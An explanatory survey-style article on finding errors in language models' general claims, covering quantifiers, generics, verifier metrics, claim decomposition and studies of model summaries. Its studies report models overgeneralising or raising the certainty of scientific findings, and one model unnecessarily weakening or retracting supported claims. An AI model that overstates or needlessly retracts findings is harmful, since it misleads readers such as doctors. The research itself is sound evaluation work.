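# Detecting errors in a language model's general claims

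## What is a general claim, and why can it not be checked like a single fact?

A large language model is a program trained on a large body of text to produce more text. People use such models to summarise documents, explain why something happened, and describe how a piece of software or another model works. The output contains errors, and researchers have built many tools to find them. Most of these tools suit statements that a reader can look up, such as a date or a quotation. But much of what people want from a model is more general, such as the main point of a report, the cause of a power cut, or how a system usually behaves. A reader cannot confirm or refute a general claim like these by finding a single line in a record. Methods for catching errors in such claims include splitting them into smaller statements, looking for contradictions among the model's own answers, weighing evidence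 for and against, running experiments, and having one model argue with another.

A *general claim* is a statement whose truth depends on many facts together, unlike a *specific claim*, which one passage, record or observation can settle. In an invented drug trial, investigators recruit 120 adults aged 18 to 65 with long-standing back pain and randomly assign them to two groups of 60. For eight weeks, one group takes the drug and the other takes a placebo, an identical-looking pill with no active ingredient. Everyone rates their pain from 0 to 10 at the start and at the end, and the investigators count a fall of two points or more as an improvement.

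| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Improved, all participants | 36 of 60 | 24 of 60 |
| Improved, moderate pain at the start | 28 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Improved, severe pain at the start | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Had nausea | 9 of 60 | 3 of 60 |

A language model reads the trial report and writes a one-line summary: "The drug relieves pain."

"The trial enrolled 120 adults" is a specific claim, because the enrolment record is enough to check it. "The drug relieves pain" is a summary conclusion. It depends on 120 pairs of scores and on how well the investigators ran the trial. If a reader takes it to cover people outside the trial, it also depends on many other patients. "The patients improved because the drug reduces inflammation" is a causal explanation, and the pain scores alone are not enough to tell whether it is true. "The model leaves side effects out of its summaries" describes how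 a system behaves. The one-line summary that omits nausea is one observation that supports this claim, but the claim is about what the model does across many reports.

The boundary between specific and general claims is not always sharp, because it depends partly on which records are available. "Of the 60 patients on the drug, 36 improved" rests on 60 pairs of scores, but a reader who has the results table can check it against one line, so for that reader it is a specific claim. It is not specific for a reader who has only the questionnaires and would have to compare all 60 pairs.

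### What would refute it

General claims fail in different ways depending on whether they say "all", "some" or "most". Logicians define these words by the sizes of sets, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* (2005) explains. Let $A$ be the set of people who took the drug and $B$ the set of people who improved. All $A$ are $B$ when $|A-B|=0$, meaning that everyone who took the drug improved. Some $A$ are $B$ when $|A\cap B|>0$. Most $A$ are $B$ when $|A\cap B|>|A-B|$, meaning that more of the people who took the drug improved than did not. In the trial, $|A\cap B|$ is 36 and $|A-B|$ is 24, so the "all" claim is false and the other two are true.

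A single exception refutes the claim that all patients improve, but no number of improved patients can prove it for patients nobody has seen yet. The philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science on this asymmetry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he also accepted that in practice one conflicting observation is never enough, because the observation may itself be a mistake. For example, a patient who reports no relief may have ticked the wrong box. By contrast, one improved patient proves the claim that some patients improve, and refuting that claim requires checking every patient.

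Checking a claim about "most" requires a count and a threshold. Logicians by default take "most" to mean more than half, but it often means something closer to a large majority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Generalized Quantifiers* attributes the difference to vagueness and to thresholds that vary with context. If 60% of patients on a drug improved, "most patients on the drug improved" is true by the default threshold but false for a reader whose threshold is two thirds.

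The model's summary contains none of these words, so it is a *generic*, a generalisation without a quantifier. People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", although only about one tick in a hundred does, and reject "humans are right-handed", although more than nine humans in ten are. Both examples come from *Generic Generalizations* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which also notes that "books are paperbacks" is false but becomes true when "usually" is added. So there is no set proportion at which a generic becomes true. Counting the 36 patients who improved on the drug and the 24 who did not can neither prove nor refute "the drug relieves pain".

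Scientists often write this way. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, give the example "statins reduce cardiovascular events" (statins are drugs that lower cholesterol), and note that "people benefit from a Mediterranean diet" can refer to some people, many people or all of them. Schiller, in *Genericity and Inductive Inference*, argues that observed cases which fit a pattern support belief in the generic claim rather than the universal one. If that is right, the form of the model's summary suits the evidence quite well. But a checker still has to decide whether to read it as "some", "most" or "all", because the verdict on the same 60 patients depends on that choice, and the wording doesn't determine how a reader will understand it.

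The verb "relieves" also makes this a claim about cause. Drug regulators use a definition from the International Council for Harmonisation's guideline *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019). It defines a treatment effect as the difference between the outcome under treatment and what would have happened to the same people without it, or with a different treatment. Nobody can observe both outcomes in one patient. Random assignment lets researchers use the placebo group's outcomes to estimate what would have happened to the drug group without the drug.

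In the trial, 60% of patients on the drug improved, but so did 40% of those on the placebo, so the estimated effect is 20 percentage points, or 12 patients in 60. (With groups this small, the usual 95% interval runs from about 2 points to about 38.) It is true that most patients who took the drug improved, but the trial does not establish the similar-sounding claim that the drug relieved most patients' pain. Even if the two percentages were exact, the drug could have helped anywhere from 20% to 60% of patients. The upper figure would require that the drug also stopped 40% of patients from improving when they otherwise would have, which is unlikely, but the totals alone cannot exclude it.

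The two groups can also be compared in more than one way. Suppose some patients in both groups also took ordinary painkillers. The ICH guideline calls this an "intercurrent event", something that happens after treatment begins and affects what the measurements mean, and describes several ways to handle it. An investigator may ask how the two groups differ regardless of what else the patients took, or how they would have differed if no other painkiller had been available. These questions may have different answers, and "the drug relieves pain" could be an answer to either.

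### Less detail, or wider scope

A claim can be general because it gives little detail (low *specificity*) or because it covers many cases (wide *scope*). Lowering specificity makes a claim weaker and more likely to be true, while widening scope makes it stronger and easier to refute. The table below combines the two for claims about every patient.

| | Pain falls by two points or more | Pain falls at all |
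|---|---|---|
| Everyone in pain who takes the drug | Strongest: the other three claims follow from it | The claim below follows from it |
| Every adult with back pain who takes the drug | The claim to the right follows from it | Weakest: it follows from each of the others |

A teenager with migraine whose score drops by one point refutes the claim at the top left and leaves the other three standing.

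This ordering holds for "all" but not for "most". In the trial, 36 of the 60 patients on the drug improved, but only 8 of the 20 with severe pain did. Someone who takes the true claim that most patients improved and narrows it to patients with severe pain ends up with a false claim. With "most", and with averages, changing the scope in either direction produces a new claim that needs its own evidence.

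The model's summary differs from the trial's findings on both dimensions. It is less likely to be false because it leaves out the two points and the eight weeks, but more likely to be false because it leaves out the back pain and the age limits. If a reader takes it to cover all pain in all people, it becomes an *overgeneralisation*, a claim with wider scope than its evidence supports.

### Faithful to the source, or true

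*Faithfulness* is agreement with the thing described, which for a summary is the source text. Truth is agreement with the world, and a description can have either one without the other. Suppose the trial report misprints the number of improvements on the drug as 46 instead of 36. A summary that repeats the 46 is faithful but false, and one that gives the correct figure of 36 is true but unfaithful.

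The gap is harder to see with a general claim. Suppose the nurses who recorded the scores knew which patients were on the drug and unintentionally rounded those patients' pain down. The report then accurately reproduces scores that are wrong. "The drug relieves pain" may be a faithful summary of that report even if the drug does nothing, and comparing the summary with the report will not uncover the mistake.

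An explanation of a model's behaviour is faithful if it matches the process that actually took place inside the model. For example, if a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the explanation that it chose the best-known city can be faithful even though the answer is false.

### Verifiers, judges and how to score them

A *verifier* is a model or procedure that labels a claim as supported or not, given some evidence. A typical example is *MiniCheck* (2024), a small fact-checking model defined as a function $M(D,c)$ that takes a document $D$ and a claim $c$ and returns 1 for "supported" and 0 for "unsupported". Such a verifier measures agreement with $D$, even when $D$ is wrong. Systems that search the web for their evidence likewise measure agreement with the search results.

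An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades an output against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) uses one to grade short statements that another model produced by splitting up a sentence. The judge checks, for instance, whether a statement makes a single verifiable proposition and keeps the qualifiers it needs. Its instructions forbid outside knowledge, and its rubric does not include whether the statement is true, which a separate verifier checks. So a good grade from an LLM judge is evidence only about the criteria in its rubric.

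Researchers test such a detector by running it on claims they already know to be right or wrong and counting the outcomes. Here are invented counts for 100 claims, 20 of them wrong.

| | Claim is wrong | Claim is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Detector passes it | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged claims that really are wrong: 15 of 25, or 60%. *Recall* is the share of wrong claims that the detector flags: 15 of 20, or 75%. *F1* combines them in a single number that stays low if either is low:

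$$F_1=\frac{2\times \text{precision}\times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\times 0.60\times 0.75}{0.60+0.75}\approx 0.67$$

Plain accuracy, the share of all 100 verdicts that are correct, is 85% here. A detector that never flagged anything would score 80%, so 85% is less impressive than it sounds. Many researchers therefore report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of wrong claims flagged (75%) and the share of right claims passed (87.5%). It is about 81% for this detector and 50% for one that never flags anything.

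Precision, recall and F1 depend on which class is being detected. If the aim is to detect right claims instead of wrong ones, the same table gives a precision of 93%, a recall of 88% and an F1 of 0.90. Macro-F1, which Magomere and colleagues use, is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, here about 0.78. Some papers define precision and recall differently. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) uses them to score a model's text instead of a detector. Its precision is the share of the text's claims that search results support. Its recall is the number of supported claims divided by the median number of claims in comparable responses, capped at 1, so a response with enough supported claims gets full recall even if it also contains errors.

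### One claim, one passage

The usual automatic check splits a text into short statements (researchers call this *decomposition*), finds evidence for each statement, and passes both to a verifier. Many general claims never reach the verifier. Song and colleagues extract only claims that describe a single event or state, and they acknowledge that some sentences cannot be split into separate facts without losing their meaning. Their example is the assertion that the impeachment of US President Andrew Johnson set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct.

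Magomere and colleagues instruct their model to leave out "pure conclusions/summaries", and to keep only the specific fact where a sentence mixes it with generic language. This rule keeps the count in "The drug relieves pain, since 36 of 60 patients improved" and drops the conclusion. *ElementCheck* (2026) prompts for concrete entities, numbers, dates or facts, and the verifiability test in *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) admits only claims that are "specific and unambiguous". Such rules sensibly aim to stop a checker from marking opinions and vague remarks as errors, but they also mean that a wrong conclusion may never be checked. By contrast, *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of the answers that Reddit generates from its users' posts, counts a statement about a pattern across comments as a claim to verify.

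A general claim that does reach the verifier meets an assumption about evidence. *MiniCheck* states it openly: a single document can validate each supported claim, because the claims are "atomic enough". Within that document the system may have to put several sentences together, so a summary of one trial report is not out of its reach in principle. Where there are several documents, it checks the claim against each one separately and takes the highest result:

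$$\max_j M(D_j,c)$$

The claim counts as supported if at least one document supports it.

This rule is right for a specific claim. If one reliable record shows that the trial enrolled 120 adults, it doesn't matter that a thousand other documents never mention the trial. But suppose the claim is the general one that "the drug relieves pain", and that one trial found relief while five found no difference from the placebo. A verifier that scores each report correctly returns 1 for the first and 0 for the other five. The maximum is 1, so the claim passes, and it would still pass after fifty more trials that found no effect. *MiniCheck* also gives the same label to a trial that found no relief and a document that does not bear on the claim. It merges the two categories because contradictions are rare in its test data.

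*MiniCheck* offers a way to relax the assumption by giving the verifier several documents at once, though none of the datasets it covers required this. With all six reports, the verifier's input would at least include the contrary evidence. Someone would still have to decide how many trials, of what size and quality, should count as support for the claim.

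## Are general claims more or less likely to be wrong than specific ones?

It depends on what makes the claim general. A claim with less detail is at least as likely to be true as the detailed claim it follows from. A claim about every case in a wide range is at most as likely to be true as the same claim about part of that range. Language models often widen claims when they summarise them.

### Less detail

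Let $S$ be a detailed claim and $G$ a vaguer one that follows from it. "Alan Turing was born in London" implies "Alan Turing was born in England". Whenever $S$ is true, $G$ is true as well, so

$$P(G)=P(S)+P(G \text{ and not } S)\ \geq\ P(S)$$

The last term in the sum is the chance that the detail is wrong but the vaguer claim is still true. This chance can be zero. For example, if a model says Turing was born in Paris, the vaguer claim that he was born in France is also wrong.

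*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) builds a correction procedure called selective abstraction on this idea. In one of its examples, from February 2023, Google's chatbot Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system, although other telescopes had taken such pictures nearly two decades earlier. Without "very first", the statement would have been true and still worth reading.

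In this procedure, the model splits its finished answer into short statements and gives each a confidence score. For every statement that scores below a chosen threshold, the model writes a series of progressively vaguer versions, ending with no statement at all, and scores those too. The procedure keeps the most detailed version that passes the threshold. The model then joins the remaining statements into a new text.

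To measure the gain in accuracy, Goren and colleagues define the risk of a text $T$ as the share of its $n$ statements that lack support:

$$R(T)=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{correct}(a_i)$$

Here $\text{correct}(a_i)$ is 1 if a model searching Wikipedia finds evidence for statement $a_i$, and 0 otherwise. On 500 hand-labelled statements, this checker had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of about 0.9. It gives a statement 0 whether Wikipedia contradicts it or doesn't mention it. A true detail that Wikipedia doesn't mention therefore counts as an error, and a vaguer version may pass only because Wikipedia covers it. Some of the measured gain probably comes from this.

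They measure the loss of information by how far a claim narrows down the possibilities. If $E$ is the set of all people and $E_c$ the set of people who fit the claim $c$, then

$$I(c)=1-\frac{\log|E_c|}{\log|E|}$$

The database Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. That gives "born in London" an information value of 0.39 and "born in England" a value of 0.28. Replacing "London" with "England" therefore keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting the statement keeps none.

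Goren and colleagues ran five models on 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions from other subjects. A higher threshold lowers both the risk and the share of information kept, so they plotted one against the other and compared the areas under the curves, where a smaller area is better. Making doubtful statements vaguer instead of deleting them reduced the area by 21% on average for the biographies and by 13% for the other questions. The largest reduction was 36%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies. They also compared the procedure with simply asking a model to revise its own answer. With the same amount of information kept, the procedure left a share of unsupported statements that was 11 percentage points lower on average for biographies and 4 points lower for the other questions. (For one of the five models, plain revision did slightly better on those other questions.)

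The amount of information lost depends on the threshold. Goren and colleagues suggest setting the threshold from a sample of questions on which a checker has already found the errors, so that the risk on new questions stays near a chosen target. In their tests, the risk stayed near the target, with some variation.

The procedure relies on the model's own confidence, so a false statement with a high confidence score stays in the text unchanged. The experiments also concern the kind of facts found in biographies. "Born in England" is vaguer than "born in London", but it is still a specific claim, since one birth record is enough to check it. Goren and colleagues say that researchers would need other measures of risk and information for summaries.

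A vague summary is guaranteed to be at least as probable as the detailed claim it summarizes only if the detailed claim implies it, and often it doesn't. For example, "Of the 60 patients on the drug, 36 improved" does not imply "the drug relieves pain", so a vague summary isn't necessarily a cautious one.

### Wider scope

Widening a claim about "all" can only lower its probability, but that says nothing about how often models widen claims in practice.

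Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured this on 4,900 summaries from ten models made by OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The models summarised 200 abstracts (the short summaries at the top of research papers), half from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from multidisciplinary ones such as *Nature*. Some models also summarised 100 full medical articles. Two people checked every original and summary for three kinds of conclusion, which the study treated as broader than the alternatives. These examples of a shift to each kind come from the study's data, slightly shortened.

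| Shift | Original abstract | Model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| To a generic | Among patients having hip or knee surgery, aspirin led to more blood clots than enoxaparin did | Enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin at preventing clots after such surgery |
| To the present tense | Drinking coffee did not result in more premature heartbeats | Drinking coffee does not significantly increase premature heartbeats |
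| To a recommendation | The results support the use of the Mediterranean diet in people who already have heart disease | The Mediterranean diet should be considered as a preferred diet for them |

A text with at least one such conclusion counted as generalised. Peters and Chin-Yee's main measure of overgeneralisation is the number of generalised summaries minus the number of generalised originals. For example, 20 of the 100 medical abstracts were generalised, compared with 65 of the 100 summaries that ChatGPT-4o wrote of them after a plain request, so the figure is 45%. The next table gives this figure for all ten models. Some models received two further prompts, one telling them to take a deep breath and work step by step, the other telling them not to introduce any inaccuracies.

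| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 17% | 26% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30% | 30% | 36% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31% | | |
| Claude 2 | −1% | | |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21% | | |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69% | 56% | 73% |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 48% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 19% | 4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | | |

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases across the three prompts, which is the study's best-known result. Comparing only totals could hide summaries that narrowed a claim, but when Peters and Chin-Yee compared each of the newer models' summaries with its own abstract, they found shifts from a broad conclusion to a narrow one in at most 7% of cases.

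Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely in every model that received the prompt except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and raised the odds overall by a factor of 1.90 (95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracies makes them more likely, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. The step-by-step prompt had no significant effect overall. Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, had a larger effect, with the odds of a generalised conclusion 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7.

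The three Claude models had the lowest rates, and none differed significantly from the abstracts, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close. It produced 40 generalised summaries per 100 abstracts (p = 0.064), and ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41 (p = 0.047). Of the two, Peters and Chin-Yee count only ChatGPT-4.5 among the models that overgeneralise.

The full articles were also compared with expert summaries of the same articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. The summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek did, and their odds of containing a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times those of the expert summaries (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread because an odds ratio exceeds the ratio of frequencies when the outcome is common.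 For example, LLaMA 3.3 had an odds ratio of 39 against the abstracts, but with a plain request 89 of its 100 summaries were generalised, compared with 20 of the 100 abstracts, or about four and a half times as many. The comparison with the experts did not include any Claude model.

### What the coding catches and what it misses

Anyone can apply these three codes to a new model's summaries, and Peters and Chin-Yee propose them as a benchmark. People apply them consistently. When a third coder classified 100 of the texts without knowing where they came from, agreement was between 0.79 and 0.95, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Coders agree more easily here than on most questions about meaning because they mainly have to look at the grammar.

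The same feature limits what the codes can find. In the back-pain trial, only 8 of the 20 patients with severe pain improved on the drug. The codes would flag "the drug relieves pain" as a present-tense generic. But they would miss the false claim that "most patients on the drug improved, however severe their pain was at the start", because it is in the past tense, has a quantifier and recommends nothing. They would also not flag a summary for a broad conclusion that was already in the abstract, whether or not the evidence supported it.

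The codes can also flag a harmless change, and they treat it the same as one that matters. The researchers who studied the Mediterranean diet had already written that their results supported its use, so the model's "should be considered" added little. A trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide found that two particular doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, and a doctor might well act on that difference.

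Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that they did not assess whether any generalisation was warranted. They took the original text as the standard, so they measured faithfulness rather than truth. Utrecht University's press release about the study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, overgeneralised their results by reporting that models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases.

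In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch makes the stronger objection that the abstract is the wrong standard. Grawitch argues that abstracts are short and cautious, that discussion sections routinely go further, and that readers expect a summary to include some of that interpretation. On this view, many of the flagged shifts are ordinary scientific inference, and the study cannot separate them from exaggeration.

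Peters and Chin-Yee had partly anticipated this. They accept that broad statements are sometimes warranted and useful, but argue that a user who asks only for a summary of a text should not get a broader claim than the text contains. Their comparison with experts also supports their case, since the people who summarised the same articles for doctors did not need the broader wording. Grawitch had already countered that *Journal Watch* is a genre with an unusually restrained style, and Peters and Chin-Yee themselves expect more hype from sources such as a university press office.

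At least one result goes against the claim that abstracts are the cautious part of a paper. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate the strength of the main claim in different parts of full articles. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. If that is right, a summary that matches a medical abstract may still be too broad, and the codes would not show it.

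So the objection is right that the 73% isn't an error rate, but it doesn't undermine the finding that several widely used models broadened what they were asked to summarise. Deciding which of the broader claims are wrong requires the underlying evidence. A rubric in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) at least uses a relevant criterion, grading a claim by how much correction it would need to represent the evidence fairly.

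### Newer models

The newest models Peters and Chin-Yee tested date from early 2025. Grawitch tried the same three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not reliably see the same shifts, but calls this result anecdotal. Two larger studies from 2026 measure related errors in newer models.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured changes in certainty instead of scope. For example, a radiology report lists a lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, and the model's paraphrase gives it as the explanation. They had models rewrite 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports, and an LLM judge compared the certainty of each rewrite with that of the original. Certainty changed in 12.5% to 75% of rewrites, depending on the model and the task. Most of the five models they focused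 on raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

Certainty is harder to measure than tense. When 129 people compared the certainty of such pairs, their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The judge matched the average human opinion better than a typical individual did, which is as much as we can expect when people agree so little.

Two of the earlier findings about scope do not hold for certainty. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a temperature of 0, but Belem and colleagues found that this setting increased distortion in every model, mostly towards more certainty. And although Claude models stayed closest to their sources in scope, Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of half the scientific findings it rewrote as news, and the larger Claude Opus 4.7 raised it in 32%. Instructions to preserve certainty, keep the meaning and add nothing unsupported roughly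 balanced the errors towards more and less certainty, but about 40% of the rewrites still differed from the original in certainty.

On the same news task, GPT-5.4 raised certainty in 15% of cases and lowered it in about 31%. OpenAI's later models lean further toward lowering certainty, at least when a user asks them to check a text. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT and asked for revisions that would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the claims and retracted another 8%, often by stating that the results did not show what the paper concluded. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or narrowed 12% and retracted almost none. When asked only to polish the text, all the models left the claims largely alone. Asking for scientific accuracy, without mentioning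 reviewers, brought back most of GPT-6 Astra's added qualifications.

In the 2025 study, a request for accuracy made most models' claims broader, but here it made them narrower. The tasks, summarizing and revising, are too different for this to show that models have changed. Neither of the 2026 studies applies the codes for generics, tense and recommendations, so it is unclear whether the rates from early 2025 still hold.

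Unlike Peters and Chin-Yee, Liao and colleagues also checked whether changes in wording were warranted. Two doctoral students read the full papers and judged 58 claims, most of which GPT-6 Astra appeared to have retracted. They agreed that 28 of its changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. All 20 changes to claims that both students found overstated or contradicted were warranted, and all 4 changes to claims that both found well supported were not. In one of the 10 unnecessary changes, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the degree of simplification in the journal *eLife*'s summaries had not been established, although the paper concluded that they simplify more than others do and its readability scores confirmed this. Readers can't tell such a retraction from a justified one by its wording.

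An LLM judge failed to replace the students. Liao and colleagues gave the judge a sheet listing each paper's methods and results and had it label the authors' original claims. Two other doctoral students checked a sample. They agreed with the judge on 9 of the 12 claims it had labelled as supported, but on none of the 12 it had labelled as overstated. The sample is small and comes from one field, but a detector of overgeneralisation needs to get the "overstated" label right.

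### How people and models read a generic

Whether rewording a claim as a generic misleads readers depends partly on how they interpret it. In a 2026 study, Peters and colleagues showed 18 research conclusions from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees, and collected 50 sets of responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion appeared in three forms: as a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, and with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated on five-point scales how widely the conclusion applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to use it, for example by sharing it.

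Overall, generics seemed to apply more widely than the same findings stated in the past tense (by 0.36 points) or with a hedge (by 0.30 points). Changing only the form of a claim therefore affects how broad it appears, which gives the coding some justification. Past-tense versions were also slightly more credible than generics, which should reassure writers who worry that careful wording sounds weak.

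Psychologists rated the generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did for how widely they apply, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek 0.53 points higher. ChatGPT-5 also rated their credibility more than one point higher than laypeople did. A scientist may therefore intend a generic more narrowly than a layperson reads it.

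Putting a generic into the past tense lowered psychologists' ratings by about half a point more than laypeople's, while the two models' ratings shifted in the opposite direction relative to laypeople's. This is a reason to be careful about using a model to judge scope, although rating a sentence in a survey is a different task from comparing it with a source.

Participants also chose the best wording for a statistically significant result with a medium effect. Of the humans, 64% preferred "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose the unqualified generic claim. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic claim 52% of the time, often giving clarity for non-experts as the reason. DeepSeek, like the humans, mostly preferred "suggests", so not all models favor generics. ChatGPT's preference for generics might explain some of the shifts in its summaries, but the survey does not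 test that.

### Distance from the source

A checker who cannot judge every claim may want to know which to check first. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, looked for warning signs in 11,943 claims by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, each citing a YouTube video. Three LLM judges compared each claim with the video's transcript, title and description.

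Two of the judges, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, marked between 3.7% and 6.5% of claims as unsupported, depending on the subject, while the third, GPT-5.2, marked between 12.2% and 18.7%. Most of the gap comes from overstatement, which was the reason for 60 to 66% of GPT-5.2's rejections but less than 18% of the other two judges'. Those two most often rejected a claim because it added a detail, such as an exact date or a name, that appeared nowhere in the source. On this evidence, claims are too specific at least as often as they are too broad, unless the judge is strict about scope. One of the two human annotators accepted 12 of the claims that GPT-5.2 had flagged, so the strictest judge isn't necessarily the most accurate.

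Two measures of distance from the source predicted errors for all three judges in all three subject areas. One is the share of the claim's noun phrases that appear word for word in the source. With other features held equal, the odds that a judge found a claim unsupported were between a fifth and a twentieth as high when all its noun phrases appeared there as when none did. The other is how similar the claim is in meaning to passages of the transcript, as calculated by a program. Errors were most common among claims far from the source on both measures. Longer claims were also more often unsupported.

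A general claim will often score as distant, because summarizing a long passage usually takes words that the passage doesn't contain. A high distance is therefore a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is wrong. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello stress that their finding is a correlation. They did not compare general claims with specific ones, so we can't conclude from the audit that generality itself raises the error rate.

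Some of the correlation may come from evidence the judges never saw. In a further test on about 1,000 claims, half of them previously labelled unsupported, Gemini 3 Flash also received the video, and the number of supported claims rose by about 125. A claim that is based on a chart shown on screen is far from anything in the transcript, and a judge with only the text will mark it unsupported even if it is right.

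## Does splitting a claim into smaller facts reveal the error?

Splitting a claim into smaller facts reveals an error in one of those facts, such as a wrong number, but often misses an error in how the facts fit together, which is where many general claims go wrong. Even when the error is in a single fact, the result depends on the evidence for each fact and the rule for combining the verdicts.

### The five steps

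Most decomposition systems extract short statements, called *subclaims*, and rewrite them so that each makes sense alone. They then find evidence for each subclaim, label the subclaim as supported or not, and combine the labels into a score or verdict for the whole text.

Suppose a model writes a longer summary of the invented back-pain trial: "In an eight-week trial with 120 adults, 36 of the 60 patients on the drug improved, so it relieves pain." Another model might extract four subclaims:

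1. The trial lasted eight weeks.
2. The trial enrolled 120 adults.
3. Of the 60 patients on the drug, 36 improved.
4. It relieves pain.

The rewriting step changes "it relieves pain" to "the drug relieves pain", because nobody can check the claim without knowing what "it" is. The verifier then compares all four subclaims with the trial report. The first three each match a line. For the last one, the verifier finds that 60% of patients improved on the drug and 40% on the placebo, so it probably answers "supported", which gives the summary a perfect score.

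If the summary had said that 46 patients improved, the third subclaim would have failed, and a reader would know which figure to correct. But splitting the summary doesn't reveal the error in its conclusion. The trial included only people aged 18 to 65 with long-standing back pain, and among those with severe pain the drug did no better than the placebo (8 of 20 improved in each group). None of the four subclaims mentions either limit. The split also removed the word "so", which marked the 36 improvements as the reason to believe the conclusion. No subclaim contains that argument, which is weak because 24 patients improved on the placebo.

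The usual rewriting, which resolves a claim's references, would not fix the claim's scope even if it were done better. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, that this lets a claim stand alone but leaves its quantifier, population, time span and measure unspecified. In the 121 works they reviewed, they found no formal specification of how to put a claim into checkable form.

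### From FActScore to FactReasoner

Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, one of the earliest of these systems, in 2023. They designed it for biographies, whose sentences mostly list facts. The score is the share of subclaims that Wikipedia supports. According to *MiniCheck*, a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 subclaims, so comparing each with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks.

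Song and colleagues criticise FActScore for leaving pronouns unresolved, as in "His notable film credits include The Game", and for extracting every statement, even those nobody could check. SAFE, a 2024 successor that searches Google, added steps to clarify vague references and remove irrelevant statements. Its extraction step still produced "3.2 is a number" and split a remark about a museum into four overlapping subclaims, starting with "Longwood House is a place".

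VeriScore, which Song and colleagues built to replace both, shows the model up to three sentences before the one it is splitting and one after, so that it can resolve pronouns as it extracts subclaims. VeriScore also keeps only verifiable statements. Three annotators preferred its lists of subclaims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgments. The comparison favoured VeriScore somewhat, because the annotators had to pick the list with the least unverifiable content, and Song and colleagues ran SAFE without its relevance check to save time and money.

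The annotators also checked 320 of the extracted claims against search results. They found support for 55% and a contradiction for 3%. The search results did not settle the other 42%, often because no result confirmed the connection between the parts of a claim. VeriScore puts contradicted and unsettled claims into one "unsupported" category, so a low score often means that the search found too little evidence, rather than that the text is wrong.

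FactReasoner changes the labelling step. Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FACTREASONER*, do not ask a model for one verdict on a subclaim and all its evidence. For each passage, they estimate the probability that it supports or contradicts the subclaim, and then combine the probabilities. In their example, one passage supports a subclaim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. Starting from even odds, the calculation is roughly

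$$P(\text{true})=\frac{0.8\times 0.1}{0.8\times 0.1+0.2\times 0.9}\approx 0.31$$

(The published figure is 0.32 because the system also assumes a 1% chance that each passage is wrong.) If a third passage contradicts the second, the probability rises to 0.59. Contrary evidence lowers the probability in this system, unlike in one that accepts a claim as soon as one document supports it.

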